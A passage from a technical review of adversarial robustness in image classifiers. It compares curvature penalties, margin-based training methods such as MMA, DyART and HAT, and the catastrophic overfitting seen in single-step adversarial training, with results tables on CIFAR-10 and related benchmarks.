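The low-curvature network had nearly the same normalised curvature as the adversarially trained one (69.5 against 63.8), but less than half its accuracy under attack. Its Hessian norm was a fifth of the standard network's, yet it was hardly more robust. The network with softplus, another smooth replacement for ReLU, showed the same pattern. Both the low-curvature and softplus networks still had steep gradients.

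CURE produced the same average gradient length as a direct gradient penalty and almost the same robust accuracy. Its normalised curvature was higher than that of either fragile low-curvature network. Smaller gradients could therefore plausibly explain much of CURE's success, at least against the small perturbations in this test. Conversely, the gradient penalty lowered normalised curvature to a third of the standard value, probably because part of the loss Hessian comes from the gradient of the logits.

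Curvature still seems to matter once the slope is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty slightly increased the gradient norm but improved accuracy under ordinary PGD. The improvement grew with the $\ell_2$ budget, from 0.8 points at 0.05 to 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. A benefit from lower curvature should grow with the budget, because the curvature term in the loss increases with the square of the perturbation's length.

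These budgets are small. Srinivas and colleagues do not state the budget for the targeted attack, but its results are close to those of ordinary PGD at 0.15. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness levels allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, more than ten times as large, so curvature could matter more in the usual CIFAR-10 tests.

Their measurements also use exact second derivatives at each image, which can miss or exaggerate how the loss bends over a longer distance. Taken at face value, the standard network's average Hessian norm means that a perturbation of length 0.15 could raise the loss by 68. That is implausible, so the average probably reflects very local bends or a few extreme images. But the low-curvature design did have an effect over longer distances, making gradients about ten times as stable as in standard networks under random noise of length up to 0.1.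 The noise test did not examine the directions that attacks use.

Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the loss can change. The bound shows that a small slope and low curvature together are sufficient for robustness, but it does not show that low curvature is necessary, as they describe it. Their data also do not show that robustness requires the lowest possible curvature. Adversarial training produced the most robust of the seven networks, but that network's normalised curvature was more than twice that of the network with both penalties.

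In the same targeted test, CURE combined with a gradient penalty reached 60.8 per cent, 5.7 points more than adversarial training, with a loss of 1.3 points in ordinary accuracy. However, the adversarial training was weak, with only three attack steps and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, so the result provides little evidence about how penalties compare with stronger versions.

### Activation functions and two kinds of curvature

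A network's activation functions are another way to control its curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied their effect on input curvature. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, the input Hessian is

$$W_1^\top\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. More strongly curved activation functions can therefore produce a more curved output. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was indeed higher with more curved activation functions.

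The main benefit of low curvature was less robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps improving robust accuracy on training images while lowering it on test images. Singla and colleagues varied the curvature with the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, whose second derivative peaks at $\beta/2$. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the networks had these accuracies under PGD at the end of training:

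| $\beta$ | Peak second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Reducing curvature narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 38.6 to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy on the training images fell. Robust accuracy on test images was lowest with the least curved activation function. SiLU ($\beta = 1$) reached 48.91 per cent, almost the same as ReLU's 49.25 per cent.

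On CIFAR-100, SiLU scored 24.3 per cent at the end of training and ReLU scored 18.8 per cent. Stopping each run at its best point gave 25.8 per cent for SiLU and 25.9 per cent for ReLU, so SiLU reduced overfitting without improving the best result. Leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a gentle slope, also overfitted less when its bend was smaller, so an activation function does not have to be smooth to reduce overfitting.

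Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. This agrees with the earlier result, since the best function in the table has a maximum of 5. They found the peak on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with three adversarial training methods. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a function with a maximum of 7 reached 54.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.4 per cent for ReLU and 48.1 per cent for Swish (another name for SiLU). Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

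Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. They measured the diagonal of the weight Hessian and found that the average size of its entries was smallest in the same range, from 4 to 10. But they measured ordinarily trained networks, so the results do not show that adversarial training has the same minimum.

The activation function's maximum second derivative is also a questionable measure of what a network can express. For the functions in this study, $\sigma_\alpha(x) = \sigma_1(\alpha x)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ controls the curvature. Changing a unit's activation function from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_\alpha$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying its incoming weights and offset by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. Networks whose activation functions have different maximum second derivatives can represent the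 same functions, so the differences in robustness must come from how training chooses the weights.

Among standard activation functions, the maximum did not predict the ranking either. ELU, with a maximum of 1.0, reached only 43.1 per cent, while GELU, with 0.8, reached 51.7 per cent.

### Current robustness records

The CURE and LLR scores date from 2018 and 2019, and networks have since become much more robust at the same CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The top model on RobustBench is a WideResNet from 2024, which Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy is 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack and 93.68 per cent on unperturbed images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the same leaderboard for its July study, and none was published after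 2024.

The second entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), has a higher AutoAttack score than the first but a lower best-known accuracy. It adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the leading network's internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but 73.10 per cent under PGD attacks that use a substitute gradient for the added operation.

The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.67 per cent under AutoAttack, which another attack lowers to 42.66 per cent. It is also an adversarially trained WideResNet, from 2023, and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The extra data and larger networks make it impossible to attribute the improvement since CURE and LLR to using adversarial examples rather than curvature penalties.

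## Experiments that enlarge or limit the margin directly

Curvature penalties change the shape of the loss and enlarge margins only indirectly. Other researchers have trained networks on the margin itself, either to enlarge it or to keep it from growing too large. The two aims are compatible because adversarial training at a fixed budget can leave some images with almost no margin while pushing the boundary well beyond the budget around others.

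### One budget for every image

A classifier can give some images a larger margin than others. If two images with different labels are 2 units apart, the boundary has to pass between them, so their margins cannot both exceed 1. Adversarial training nevertheless applies the same perturbation budget to every image.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) worked out how adversarial training affects a single image's margin. Each successful update lowers the highest loss within the budget. If the budget equals the margin, the worst perturbation lies on the boundary, and lowering the loss there moves the boundary away from the image. If the budget is smaller than the margin, the update raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin can shrink.

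For example, let the loss be the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, so that the label changes when the loss crosses zero. Suppose a perturbation of size $\delta$ gives a loss of $\delta - 0.2$. The margin is then 0.2, and the worst-case loss within a perturbation budget of 0.5 is 0.3. An update that changes the loss to $0.5\delta - 0.05$ lowers the worst-case loss to 0.2 but halves the margin to 0.1.

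### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues' alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{\text{misclassified}} \ell(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the margin and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The first sum enlarges the margins of correctly classified images until they reach $d_{\max}$. The second applies the ordinary loss to the rest.

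Differentiating the margin looks difficult, because finding it is itself an optimisation problem. But a small change in the weights has a simple effect. Let $F$ be the true logit minus the highest other logit, and let $\hat{x}$ be the boundary point nearest the image, where $F = 0$. If the change raises $F$ at $\hat{x}$ by 0.1 and the slope of $F$ there is 2, the boundary moves outwards by 0.05. In general, for the $\ell_2$ norm,

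$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta F(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x F(\hat{x})\|_2}$$

Lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point therefore enlarges the margin. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, but the algorithm correctly lowers the loss.)

For each correctly classified image, MMA runs PGD with a budget stored for that image, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the network's prediction changes. The distance to this point becomes the image's new budget. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, the network trains on the boundary point. MMA minimizes the cross-entropy at that point without dividing by the slope, so it follows the margin gradient only approximately.

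Ding and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with PGD from ten random starts, and with adversarial examples made for 31 other networks. The table gives $\ell_\infty$ budgets in brightness levels:

| Training | Unperturbed | Attack budget 4 | Attack budget 8 | Attack budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
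| PGD, budget 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| PGD, budget rising to 24 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Doubling the PGD training budget from 8 to 16 lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points and did not improve robustness to attacks of size 8. With a budget of 24, training failed and the network did little better than guessing. Raising the budget gradually over 50 epochs avoided this failure, as expected from the analysis, because a small early budget is less likely to exceed the margins.

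MMA kept 84.4 per cent ordinary accuracy with a much larger target, $d_{\max} = 32$, because it trains on boundary points and never on points beyond the boundary. It was 6.6 points more accurate than PGD training at size 8 against attacks of size 16, but only 0.7 points more accurate against attacks of size 8. TRADES was 5.7 points better than MMA against attacks of size 8.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 training images. After PGD training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, 37.8 per cent had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4 per cent after MMA training. Other images had margins above 2.5 in the PGD-trained network. They concluded that PGD training "gives up" on hard images. But their definition gives misclassified images a margin of zero, so ordinary classification errors may explain part of the difference.

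### Following the boundary during training

The margin gradient can also show how an update moves the boundary relative to each image. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied it by the rate at which training changes the weights:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,d(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta F(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x F(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

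Here $q = 2$ for the $\ell_2$ norm and $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

In one experiment, researchers ran a single step of adversarial training on each of two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42 per cent robust accuracy. In both networks, the boundary moved towards about 29 per cent of the correctly classified images whose margins were below the perturbation budget of 8/255. The step used these same images, so adversarial training reduced the margins of some images it was supposed to protect. The researchers measured only one step on one batch, and later steps could reverse these reductions.

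Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a cost that depends on the margin $R$:

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The loss falls fastest at small margins, so training should favour the most vulnerable images. Unlike MMA, DyART keeps the division by the slope. It measures the margin to a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the image, replacing the highest wrong logit with a smooth combination of all the wrong logits so that the search takes no longer when there are more classes. DyART needs correctly classified images, so it begins with ten epochs of ordinary training.

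On the naturally trained network, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins from 29.2 to 15.3 per cent among images within 4/255 of the boundary. The exponential loss probably explains little of this reduction. With the CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, an image just inside the threshold still gets 83 per cent of the weight given to an image at the boundary. Training at the boundary and ignoring images beyond the threshold may matter more.

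Xu and colleagues compared several methods under AutoAttack, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT gives extra weight to images whose predicted labels change after few attack steps.

| Training | Unperturbed | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
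| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA was less robust than adversarial training at every budget, so its earlier advantage at 16/255 disappeared with stronger attacks and a better-trained baseline. DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than that of adversarial training, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it improved ordinary accuracy from 48.1 to 49.7 per cent and robust accuracy from 16.5 to 18.0.

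These gains are small compared with the differences between laboratories' results. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.96 per cent for adversarial training with the same WideResNet architecture, 2.2 points less than Xu and colleagues report. Only comparisons within one experimental setup can therefore reveal an improvement of a point or two.

### Which components matter

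Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of DyART make it work. They started from an older method by Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the margin at the image as the logit difference divided by the difference in the logits' gradients, and penalises estimates below a chosen minimum. They then added parts of DyART and trained a VGG-16, an older and smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

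The table shows the version of each method that did best under APGD-CE, the cross-entropy version of PGD in AutoAttack. The budget was 8/255.

| Training | Unperturbed | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin penalty | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training and exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
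| Simple penalty with margins from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Simple penalty with FAB and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and using the exponential loss both help, but that conclusion depends on measuring robustness with the APGD-CE attack. The network with the highest APGD-CE score had almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

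A likely cause is gradient masking. Because second derivatives are slow to compute, the simple penalty treats the slope in the denominator as a constant during each update. The network can then lower the penalty by scaling up all its logits, which does not move the boundary. Large logits make APGD-CE ineffective, but AutoAttack also includes attacks that do not depend on logit scale, and these still work.

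Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeded because it calculates the margin gradient more accurately. The theory supports this, but the experiment did not test it separately, since no tested network had every part of DyART except the correct gradient. The correct gradient was also not enough to make a network robust, as the DyART network chosen for the highest ordinary accuracy, 84.89 per cent, had an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.01 per cent.

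### Excess margin and helper examples

A larger margin can also reduce accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training enlarges the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness requires, which they argue contributes to the loss of ordinary accuracy. The large high-frequency margins described earlier were another case in which the boundary moved where the training attack did not push it.

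Their helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third term to the TRADES loss. If $x'$ is the adversarial example for an image $x$, the helper example lies twice as far away in the same direction:

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2(x' - x)$$

The helper example takes the label that an ordinarily trained network predicts for $x'$. Suppose the perturbation budget is 8/255 and the ordinary network classifies the perturbed image of a cat as a dog. TRADES encourages the new network to keep predicting "cat" at 8/255, while the helper example trains it to predict "dog" at 16/255. The boundary should then fall between 8/255 and 16/255. If the ordinary network still classifies $x'$ as a cat, the helper example keeps the label "cat" and encourages a larger margin.

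Two other groups compared HAT with TRADES under AutoAttack at 8/255. Yang, Kong and Kim used WideResNets in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2023), and Liang, Qian and colleagues used 18-layer networks in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022).

| Dataset and network | Unperturbed, TRADES | Unperturbed, HAT | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, HAT |
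|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.86% | 86.98% | 54.31% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 62.23% | 60.42% | 29.07% | 29.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.57% | 85.95% | 48.33% | 47.28% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 91.25% | 92.88% | 53.44% | 51.06% |

HAT improved ordinary accuracy in three of the four tests. Robust accuracy also improved in one of these, with the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, but fell by between 1 and 2.4 points in the other two. In the fourth test, on CIFAR-100, HAT lowered ordinary accuracy. The results support the claim that some margin reduces accuracy, but not that training can always remove that margin without affecting robustness.

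### More or less pressure near the boundary

GAIRAT and DyART prioritize images near the boundary, while MMA gives them smaller perturbations. Moderate-margin training, by Liang and colleagues, also gives these images smaller perturbations. It sorts correctly classified images into three groups by their margins in a network trained at 8/255. The nearest 40 per cent are perturbed by up to 5/255, the next 30 per cent by up to 10/255 and the farthest 30 per cent by up to 15/255. Misclassified images are not perturbed. Because calculating margins is slow, in practice the method uses the size of each image's largest logit instead.

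The method also uses a stronger loss on adversarial examples and a teacher network trained at 6/255, whose logits the new network imitates on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 85.3 per cent ordinary accuracy and 48.5 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 83.5 and 47.7 for standard adversarial training. These results combine all three changes, so they do not isolate the effect of the budgets.

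One of their comparisons suggests that the exact budget near the boundary matters little. Increasing it from 3/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under PGD only from 55.2 to 55.7 per cent. Assigning more images to the low-budget group had a larger effect, lowering accuracy under PGD from 55.6 to 52.1 per cent and raising ordinary accuracy from 85.3 to 87.7 per cent.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues identified training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a budget of 0.8/255 could cause it to misclassify, and varied the perturbations for these images alone. This affected ordinary accuracy but hardly changed robust accuracy, even when they removed the perturbations completely. Reducing the perturbations for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

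Robust accuracy may not reflect the effect, because an image whose margin grows from 0.8/255 to 4/255 still does not count as robust at 8/255.

Wang and colleagues' full method uses smaller perturbations for these images and adds a penalty when the network's prediction for a mixture of two adversarial versions of an image differs from the corresponding mixture of its predictions for the unperturbed versions. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised ordinary accuracy from 82.9 to 83.7 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7 to 47.9 per cent. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy rose from 56.6 to 58.5 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0 to 25.7 per cent.

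Giving vulnerable images more weight in training can also work. Yang, Kong and Kim multiplied the TRADES penalty by the probability that the network assigns to wrong labels on the adversarial example, and also softened the training labels. This raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet from 85.9 to 87.7 per cent on unperturbed images and from 54.3 to 55.2 per cent under AutoAttack. In the same tests, GAIRAT appeared to beat the other methods, with 67.3 per cent under 20-step PGD, only because that attack is weaker. Under AutoAttack it scored 46.4 per cent.

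### How much margin the data allow

The training data limit how large a useful perturbation budget can be. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest $\ell_2$ distance between training images with different labels is 1.375. For any smaller budget, some classifier could label every training image correctly under all allowed perturbations.

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* argues for a smaller maximum perturbation in training. For each image, the paper takes the 3,072 nearest images from another class and finds their weighted average that lies closest to the original. The smallest such distance is 0.578, so a perturbation of that length can turn one training image into a mixture of images from another class. Most of the close mixtures looked like strongly blurred versions of the original, with no recognisable object, so training the network to give these mixtures the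 original label adds label noise.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is large enough for this, since changing 340 of the 3,072 input values by that amount gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.578. But the single worst case sets the limit. Only 132 of 450,000 combinations of image and rival class had a mixture closer than 1.375, and adding those mixtures to the training set had no measurable effect on accuracy for new images.

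A looser criterion gave 26,608 mixtures, each closer to its image than half the distance to the nearest image of the rival class. Adding these to the training set with the original labels lowered test accuracy, though the network still fitted the original training images. Adding them also raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52.1 to 60.0 per cent. These results therefore support smaller budgets on particular images more than one low budget everywhere. On MNIST, no mixture met even the looser criterion.

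### Whether curvature changed too

The main experiments on MMA, DyART, their components and moderate-margin training measured margins, boundary speed or accuracy, but not Hessian eigenvalues or principal curvatures, so they cannot show whether a network's margin can grow while its curvature stays the same.

Ding and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines from images to perturbed versions that had failed to fool the network. These plots show the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. An early version of MMA had "flatter" curves than PGD training, and this flatness made the nearest boundary harder for PGD to find during training. Adding the ordinary loss on unperturbed images made the curves steeper and improved the results.

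Wang and colleagues use a penalty that acts on curvature. They prove that for very small perturbations it depends only on the second and higher derivatives of the network's output. But they report only accuracy in their main results, so the contribution of lower curvature remains unknown.

A linear classifier's margin can change without any change in curvature. If a boundary is curved, its margin limits how sharply it can bend towards an image, but enlarging the margin forces the boundary to flatten only if its curvature was already close to that limit. Comparing the DyART and adversarially trained WideResNets would be useful because they have almost the same ordinary accuracy but different robust accuracy.

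## Training against weak attacks, and when curvature returns

Adversarial training against an attack that takes only one or two gradient steps can produce a network with a sharply curved loss and no robustness to stronger attacks. Researchers have studied this failure closely because single-step training takes much less computation than training against many-step PGD. In this failure, curvature and robustness change within a single training run, whereas most of the earlier evidence compares separately trained networks.

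### How a network can defeat a single-step attack

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at one point per image, where the FGSM step ends. Training can do this by making the network robust, or by curving the loss so that the step ends where the loss is low.

Suppose $t$ is the distance from an image along the FGSM direction, in brightness levels, and two networks have the losses

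$$\ell_A(t) = 0.1 + 0.05t, \qquad \ell_B(t) = 0.1 + 0.7t - 0.0875t^2$$

With a budget of 8, network A's loss rises to 0.5, which is below log 2, so the label never changes along this line. Network B's loss rises to 1.5 at $t = 4$ and falls back to 0.1 at $t = 8$, and its label can change at about $t = 1$. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at $t = 8$, where network B has the lower loss. PGD with steps of 2 would stop at the peak and reveal network B's weakness.

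In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) called this second kind of solution a "degenerate global minimum" of single-step training. They examined an Inception v3 network for ImageNet that earlier researchers had trained on a variant of FGSM. A single-step attack reached 19 per cent of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7 per cent on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer on the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat near the images.

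The trained network was also more vulnerable to perturbations made for other networks than to those made for itself. With a budget of 16/256, its error rate was 26.6 per cent on single-step examples computed from its own gradients, but 36.3 per cent on examples computed from an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker without access to the network did better than one with access, which is a sign of gradient masking. To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues added training examples made for other, fixed networks, since the network in training cannot weaken those.

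### The number of attack steps

Qin and colleagues measured how the number of PGD steps in training affects the local linearity measure, the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and tested it with their multi-targeted attack:

| PGD steps in training | Local linearity measure | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack |
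|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

When the attack went from two steps to four, the linearity measure fell about a hundredfold and the network became robust. Another twelve steps added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. In these experiments, the attack had to be strong enough to keep the loss nearly linear, but strengthening it further brought little benefit.

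Two steps can be enough, depending on the budget and the training schedule. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) reached 48.4 per cent robust accuracy with two-step PGD at the same budget, using a ResNet-18. They attribute the difference from Qin and colleagues' result partly to their learning-rate schedule, which may act like early stopping, and partly to the way each attack takes its steps. At a budget of 16/255, their two-step training averaged 9.9 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs kept their robustness and others lost it.

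### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training usually works at first. In catastrophic overfitting, the network gains robustness for several epochs and then suddenly loses it to multi-step attacks, while FGSM appears to become less effective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed this with a measure called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\, \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

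Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The measure is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the budget and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are perpendicular. In the two-variable example from the beginning, moving −0.2 along $u$ changes the gradient from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,1)$, so the cosine between them is 0.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their ResNet-18 collapsed around epoch 23. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent higher than under FGSM, so the single step approximated the worst case well.

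More frequent measurements show that linearity starts to disappear before robustness does. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD every 50 batches. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD accuracy fell only after that. The main drop took about 75 batches. In a run reported in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

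Pan found that 16 per cent of the images that were robust before the collapse lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. Images that lost robustness early tended to have a small difference between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. In a second training run, images lost robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

After the collapse, the loss can resemble that of network B. Teymourian and colleagues took a network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths. A step of 2/255 fooled it far more often than a step of 6/255. The network had become accurate only at certain distances from the image, not throughout the budget.

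Curvature rises during PGD training too. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tracked the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. On CIFAR-10, it grew at a similar rate under FGSM and PGD training in the first epochs, then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM. On a modified version of the dataset, its final value was 100 times as high under FGSM as under PGD. PGD training therefore limits how much curvature a network develops as it learns. The final curvature is low compared with that of other trained networks, though still higher than when training began.

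The collapse is stronger evidence of a link between curvature and robustness than a comparison of two fully trained networks, because the architecture, data and training method stay the same and the weights are only a few hundred updates apart. But the link may differ from the one in the 2018 theorem, where higher curvature brings the boundary closer if the slope and loss gap stay fixed. In the collapse, curvature also makes the training attack fail, so the network trains on examples that are no longer adversarial and nothing in the objective preserves its robustness.

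### A single filter

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a budget of 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels. One filter came to resemble a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Only that filter's weights kept growing after the collapse.

On a clean image, this filter's output was negative at most positions, so the ReLU set it to zero there. Slight random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive. A ReLU passes on a gradient only when it is active, so the noise changed the input gradient almost completely. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the failure.

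### Random starts and GradAlign

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020, found that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget helped prevent it. They suggested that the random start helped by making the training examples more varied, since ordinary FGSM perturbations always lie at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety was not the problem.

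They proposed instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM with the recommended random start produces perturbations about as long in $\ell_2$ as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with the plain 7/255 step reached 45.4 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 45.6 with the random start and 36.4 with the full 8/255 step, with each run stopped before any collapse. However, perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, because a later method, N-FGSM, prevents the collapse with more noise and longer perturbations, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out. N-FGSM also fails at larger budgets, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

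Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. For a small perturbation $\eta$, this penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\|(H\eta)_\perp\|_2^2}{2\,\|g\|_2^2}$$

where $(H\eta)_\perp$ is the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to the gradient $g$. GradAlign therefore penalises curvature relative to slope, and only when it turns the gradient. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is curved, but its gradient always points the same way, so it incurs no penalty.

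The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the same budget as in training.

| Training | Unperturbed, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Unperturbed, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM and gradient-length penalty | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
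| FGSM and CURE penalty | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, and GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign and the CURE curvature penalty, which limit curvature in different ways, each prevented FGSM training from collapsing at both budgets, though neither matched ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign network's accuracy was 44.5 per cent at 8/255 and 20.6 per cent at 16/255, so gradient masking does not explain its robustness. The penalty made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, because each update has to differentiate through an input gradient.

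On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign brought no clear benefit. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start failed, with 0.1 per cent robust accuracy against 20.6 per cent for plain FGSM. The ImageNet experiments required too much computation to repeat with several random seeds, so the random start may not typically do worse than plain FGSM.

### Later remedies

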